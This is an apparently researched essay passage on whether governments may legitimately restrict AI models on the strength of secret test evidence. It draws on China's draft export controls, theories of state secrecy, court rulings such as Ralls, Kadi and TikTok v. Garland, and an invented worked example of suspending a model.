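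The main reported reasons for these American proposals were that businesses would come to depend on Chinese models and that Chinese companies had copied American ones. Neither reason requires evidence that a model helps anyone build a weapon, and limiting how American businesses use the models would not stop an attacker from downloading the weights. Officials could safely publish most of the evidence for dependence, such as how many companies use the models.

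China's draft rules go further, and the reasons given for them are closer to safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that on 16 October China proposed export controls on advanced AI, including model weights, citing the risk that malicious groups would use it to attack critical infrastructure. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, so its effect on future open releases is unclear. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering covered exports immediately, before the rules were final.

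The draft sets its thresholds by size and rank, including 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and a place among the world's top ten models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A government can apply these thresholds without citing any secret finding, and outsiders can count a published model's parameters. But the thresholds avoid the problem of undisclosed evidence by leaving out how dangerous a model is. A large model may be harmless, and a small one may be dangerous after further training on the right data.

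## Can a restriction based on secret evidence be legitimate?

China's draft thresholds would regulate developers using numbers that anyone can read. When a government restricts a model because of a secret test, developers and their customers must obey a decision whose reasons they may never see. Whether the government may bind people with such a test is a separate question from whether the test is right.

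An official may have a correct finding but no legal power to act on it. Criminal courts sometimes follow a fair procedure and still reach the wrong result, and people accept the verdict until an appeal overturns it. In the earlier worked example, an independent reviewer's endorsement raised the probability that a model was dangerous to 80%. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the developer had a chance to reply or that anyone will check the decision later.

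*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches secret uses of power through a feature of political authority that philosophers call content-independence. A valid law binds people because of who made it and how, whether or not they agree with its content. If so, a government doesn't have to convince everyone that a model is dangerous before restricting it. But people still need some way to tell whether officials stayed within their authority, and secrecy can hide that as well as the evidence.

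### Can the public consent to a secret?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) defended some government secrecy in *Democratic Secrecy*, arguing that some of the best reasons for it rest on the same democratic values as the case against it. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes him on the difficulty that citizens cannot evaluate some policies because evaluating them in public would defeat the policies.

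Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, separates two arguments in Thompson's essay. The first is that secrecy is justified when it is necessary. She thinks this argument may rest on an unstated appeal to consent, since Thompson remarks that citizens might well agree to such policies if they had the opportunity. The second is that there should be "second-order publicity" about "first-order secrecy", meaning that officials may hide a fact as long as the decision to hide it is public and open to challenge.

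Necessity alone is a weak justification for secrecy, because it can be claimed for almost anything and the officials who claim it are usually the only people who know the facts. The Blog of the APA (2026) gives the example of Poland, whose government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. Polish leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and considered the secrecy a necessary security measure.

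Second-order publicity is more demanding. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already set out its conditions in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are keeping its details secret. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards.

A legislature could meet these conditions for AI models. It could debate and pass a law that lets an agency block the release of any model that gives beginners more than a stated amount of extra help with biological weapons. The law would also let the agency keep the test tasks and transcripts secret, so voters would know the rule but not which laboratory step the agency had tested.

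Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, raises a serious objection. Nobody can publicly estimate how much harm a disclosure would do without revealing the secret, so democracies leave the estimate to the executive, the very body they want to check. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Officials can also claim that explaining their reasons would be dangerous, or give reasons too general to dispute.

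Thompson's example is the American intelligence budget. The Constitution requires the government to account for its spending, but for most of half a century officials refused to publish even the total, saying it would endanger sources and methods. Congress required publication in 2007, and the total has come out every year since without any obvious damage. The government's refusal to release its AI testing framework in the Protect Democracy lawsuit is similar, because the framework is a set of rules and Thompson's argument requires the rules to be public.

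Sagar's objection is strongest if the executive has the last word on what to disclose, but a state can give someone else the final decision. Mokrosinska describes a case in which a Belgrade organisation asked Serbia's intelligence agency for information. The country's Information Commissioner ordered the agency to release it, and the agency refused. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held that the refusal violated the organisation's right to receive information. The commissioner's order didn't make the agency comply, but it gave the court a clear decision from outside the agency to enforce.

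Sagar also argues against giving secret evidence no weight at all. A democracy lets its government keep secrets because it assumes some information must stay secret, so it would be contradictory to ignore information merely because it is secret. He concludes that citizens need either the evidence itself or confidence that officials have withheld it fairly. When evidence about AI models is hazardous, only that confidence is possible.

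### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen uses the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, and deep secrets, which they don't. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her work last week but not what anyone said, the conversation is a shallow secret. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, it is a deep one.

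Pozen measures the depth of a government secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sorts of people matter because officials with different jobs notice different problems. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a prime minister, which may well go ahead if only CIA officers know about it. If a few Justice Department lawyers also hear of it, they will probably object that it is illegal, even though the public still knows nothing.

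He thinks that democracies can justify shallow secrets but hardly ever deep ones, and his argument depends on when people consent. Voters can first set a rule for how much secrecy to allow. Officials then keep a particular secret under that rule, and later the public learns enough to judge whether they used the rule properly. With a deep secret, the public doesn't know there is anything to judge. Lawsuits and freedom of information requests don't help much, because the person asking has to know roughly what to ask for.

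An order to withdraw a model already on sale cannot be a deep secret. Customers noticed at once when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, although they did not learn the evidence. But if officials persuaded a developer to shelve an unreleased model during a private review, outsiders might never learn that the model existed or that anyone had tested it. By Pozen's measures, the NSA's classified threshold for covered models would be a shallower secret if congressional committees could read it too, because the committees answer to different people.

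Pozen's main remedy is to make officials disclose the *kinds* of decisions they make, their reasons, the procedure and the legal authority, while keeping the contents of each decision secret. An AI testing agency could report every quarter how many models it had reviewed, how many releases it had asked developers to delay and which law it had relied on. Because there are few frontier models, journalists might work out which one was delayed, but this would do little to help an attacker as long as the weights stayed closed.

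How deep a secret is depends on how it is described. Everyone knows that governments test AI models for dangers, so no test is a deep secret when described that broadly. But almost every test is one if the description includes which laboratory step was tested on a given day, which hardly anyone outside the agency knows. An official defending a secret will naturally choose the broad description. Pozen calls this the "problem of specification" and admits that he has no categorical answer, though he thinks people's reasonable expectations can help.

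Under Immanuel Kant's publicity test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a principle stated generally enough will nearly always pass. Police cannot announce the date of a raid without ruining it, but they can announce that they sometimes raid without warning. Similarly, "The government may restrict models that threaten national security" passes easily, but a developer would learn almost nothing from it. A more useful rule would name the harm, how much extra help toward it counts, and the model used for comparison, because people could then say what evidence would count against a restriction.

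Knowing that a secret exists may also be of little use. Condon, in the *Washington University Law Review*, examines shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. Someone who suspects such conduct has a reason to sue but may be unable to prove anything without the hidden material, so it matters a great deal what courts will let the two sides see.

### What courts have required

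American and European courts have dealt with secret evidence mainly in cases about foreign investment, sanctions and terrorism suspects. None of the cases discussed here concerned an AI model, so a court would have to decide how far to apply them to one.

#### Ralls: the unclassified file

Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four American companies to develop wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* explains that the government typically shared none of its reasons, classified or not, in such cases.

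In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the president had taken Ralls's property without due process of law. According to the law firm Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to*, the government had to give the company the unclassified material behind the decision and a chance to rebut it. The government did not have to hand over classified evidence.

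The judges reviewed only how the president had reached his decision, because the law bars courts from reviewing his finding that the wind farms were a threat. They also held that Ralls had not given up its rights by skipping the voluntary review before the purchase. This is relevant to AI because officials have criticised a developer for not waiting for a voluntary review.

Four months after the ruling, CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The government had previously shared nothing, though it evidently had plenty it could share. Mondaq's copy of the same article notes that the litigation had not changed the decision that Ralls must sell. A right to reply does not guarantee that officials will change their minds, and Ralls could reply only after they had decided.

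An AI developer would have to show that a restriction took away property or liberty that the Constitution protects. Ralls could show this easily because it fully owned the companies it was ordered to sell. A developer owns its model weights, but a court might see a temporary limit on who may use them as less serious than a forced sale.

#### Kadi: reasons, and evidence for them

In October 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. He saw none of the evidence. In 2008 the EU's top court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The court accepted that the authorities could freeze a suspect's money without warning, since he might otherwise move it, but they then had to tell him their reasons. It left the freeze in place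 for up to three months to give the authorities time to correct the procedure.

The EU gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list. In 2013 the court ruled for him again because the EU had produced no evidence to support its allegations. The court held that judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis, not just that the reasons sound plausible. If the evidence is too sensitive to show the person, the authorities can show it to the judges and give the person a summary. The judges must then consider whether the person's inability to answer the secret evidence makes it less convincing.

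This is a much stronger check than the one in *Ralls*, because European judges can ask whether the secret evidence supports the decision. The court also dealt sensibly with urgency. If officials fear that people are misusing a closed model, they can have the developer switch it off and can explain their decision soon afterwards, because the developer can switch it back on.

#### Britain's special advocates

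Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates in some cases that involve secret evidence. These are lawyers with security clearance who read the secret material and argue for the person it concerns. After reading it, they normally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. Unlike a trusted reviewer, a special advocate has the job of challenging the evidence.

The ban on discussion is a serious handicap. A suspect might have an innocent explanation for a meeting, but the advocate cannot ask about it if the suspect does not know it is in the file. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. It held that suspects under these orders must be told enough of the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions, even where the government wanted to keep those allegations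 secret.

The handicap would be worse in an AI case. An engineer who knows how the model behaves is most likely to spot a mistake in a secret test, and few lawyers could find one alone. A special advocate would need technical help, and the developer would need to know at least what kind of test the government had run.

Britain's courts have also found that secret evidence may add very little. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court read a secret judgment at a closed hearing, then said that nothing in it could have affected its reasoning. In 2013 a majority struck down the ban because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond beforehand and had not justified singling it out when other Iranian banks posed similar risks. The same issue arises with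 an AI model's marginal uplift, since an official who restricts one model has to explain why comparable ones stay on sale.

#### TikTok: a decision on the public record

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The government filed classified evidence in court that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025 without relying on that evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that he was pleased the court had not considered the classified evidence, because he thought using secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns.

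The public evidence was enough partly because the court did not require the government to prove that China had already taken Americans' data from TikTok. TikTok collected data on about 170 million American users, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand it over. In AI testing, this is closer to being unable to rule out a danger than to finding one. Members of Congress had also received classified briefings, so secret evidence may have helped to pass a law that the court upheld on public evidence alone.

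Congress based its TikTok law on public facts, such as who owned the app. A law that set general duties for AI developers could do the same. An order against one model because of its score on a secret test could rest on public facts only if officials published some of the results.

### Procedures that would make a restriction easier to accept

These cases protect whoever loses something through a restriction. They protect the public much less, because a developer can receive the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and settle with the government without making it public. Thompson and Pozen are more concerned with citizens in general. The law and the theory support five procedures, though some have much better legal support than others.

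| Procedure | Support in law | Support in theory |
|---|---|---|
| A published rule saying what harm justifies a restriction and who decides | Indirect: Congress had passed public laws in *Ralls* and *TikTok*, but the rulings were about other questions | Strong: Thompson's second-order publicity and Pozen's disclosure rules |
| A statement of what type of evidence officials have | Partial: the EU and British courts require a summary for the person affected, not for the public | Strong: it keeps the secret shallow |
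| A chance for the developer to rebut | Strong: *Ralls* for unclassified evidence, *Kadi* for the stated reasons | Strong: people need reasons before they can contest a decision |
| An independent reader of the secret evidence | Strong in Europe through judges and special advocates; *Ralls* does not require it | Strong: Pozen wants different kinds of people to know a secret |
| An expiry date, with a review | None of these rulings requires one | Strong: Gutmann and Thompson ask for review afterwards |

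The first and last procedures come mainly from theory, so legislators would probably have to create them. The case for an expiry date also draws on experience. Chinen recalls that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and was associated with the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Both claims were false, and the invasion cut the debate short. Chinen argues that people should heavily discount an official's appeal to secrecy if the official doesn't give satisfactory answers to hard questions. With an expiry date, somebody has to ask those questions again at a fixed time, when a mistaken restriction on a model can still end.

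### The procedures applied to one model

Suppose a law lets an agency suspend a closed model for 60 days. The agency must first have run a randomised trial in which the model raised beginners' success at a step towards a biological weapon by at least ten percentage points over the best model already on sale. It can renew the suspension only if an independent reader agrees that the evidence still meets this test. (The law and the numbers are invented.)

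On the first day, the agency suspends a model and publishes a single page. It says that the danger is biological and reports that, as at the invented laboratory, 15 of 30 volunteers succeeded with the new model and four of 30 with the older one. It withholds the step, the substitute bacterium and the transcripts. If the agency thought that even the success counts would help an attacker, it could publish only the group sizes and the fact that the gap was more than ten percentage points.

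Within a week, the developer receives the unclassified records, including the settings the agency used for both models. A special advocate with laboratory experience reads the rest. The developer's engineers notice that the agency had capped the length of the older model's answers, so volunteers using it often received incomplete instructions. They can find this mistake without knowing which step the volunteers attempted.

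The agency corrects the setting and repeats the comparison with 60 new volunteers, randomly assigned to the two models. Of the 30 using each model, 15 succeed with the new one and 13 with the older one. The gap shrinks from 37 points to about seven, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19 points in the older model's favour to 32 in the new one's. The independent reader, chosen by lot, reports that the evidence no longer meets the legal test, and the suspension ends on day 60.

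The confidence interval includes gains well above ten points. If the law had required the developer to *rule out* a gain of that size, the same results would have justified renewing the suspension. The outcome therefore depends on the burden of proof. Legislators chose that burden in public, and voters who dislike it can ask them to change it without seeing the secret evidence.

The public must still trust the reader's word that the bacterium was a fair substitute. The developer also lost 60 days of sales because of the agency's mistake. A shorter suspension would cost the developer less but might not leave time to repeat the trial.

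Customers could not have found the mistake, because the law gave the settings only to the developer. If the developer had settled quietly with the agency, the error might have stayed hidden. Requiring the independent reader to report even when the two sides settle would help, as would publishing the settings along with the counts.

For a model with open weights, the agency would have to act before the release, and an expiry date would be riskier. If the suspension lapsed before the repeat trial was finished, the developer could publish the weights, and the publication could not be undone. If the suspension instead lasted until the agency finished, the agency could block the release by working slowly. Rather than leave the decision to the agency, legislators could let the independent reader, who gains nothing from delay, grant a single extension if the testing was unfinished for good reason.
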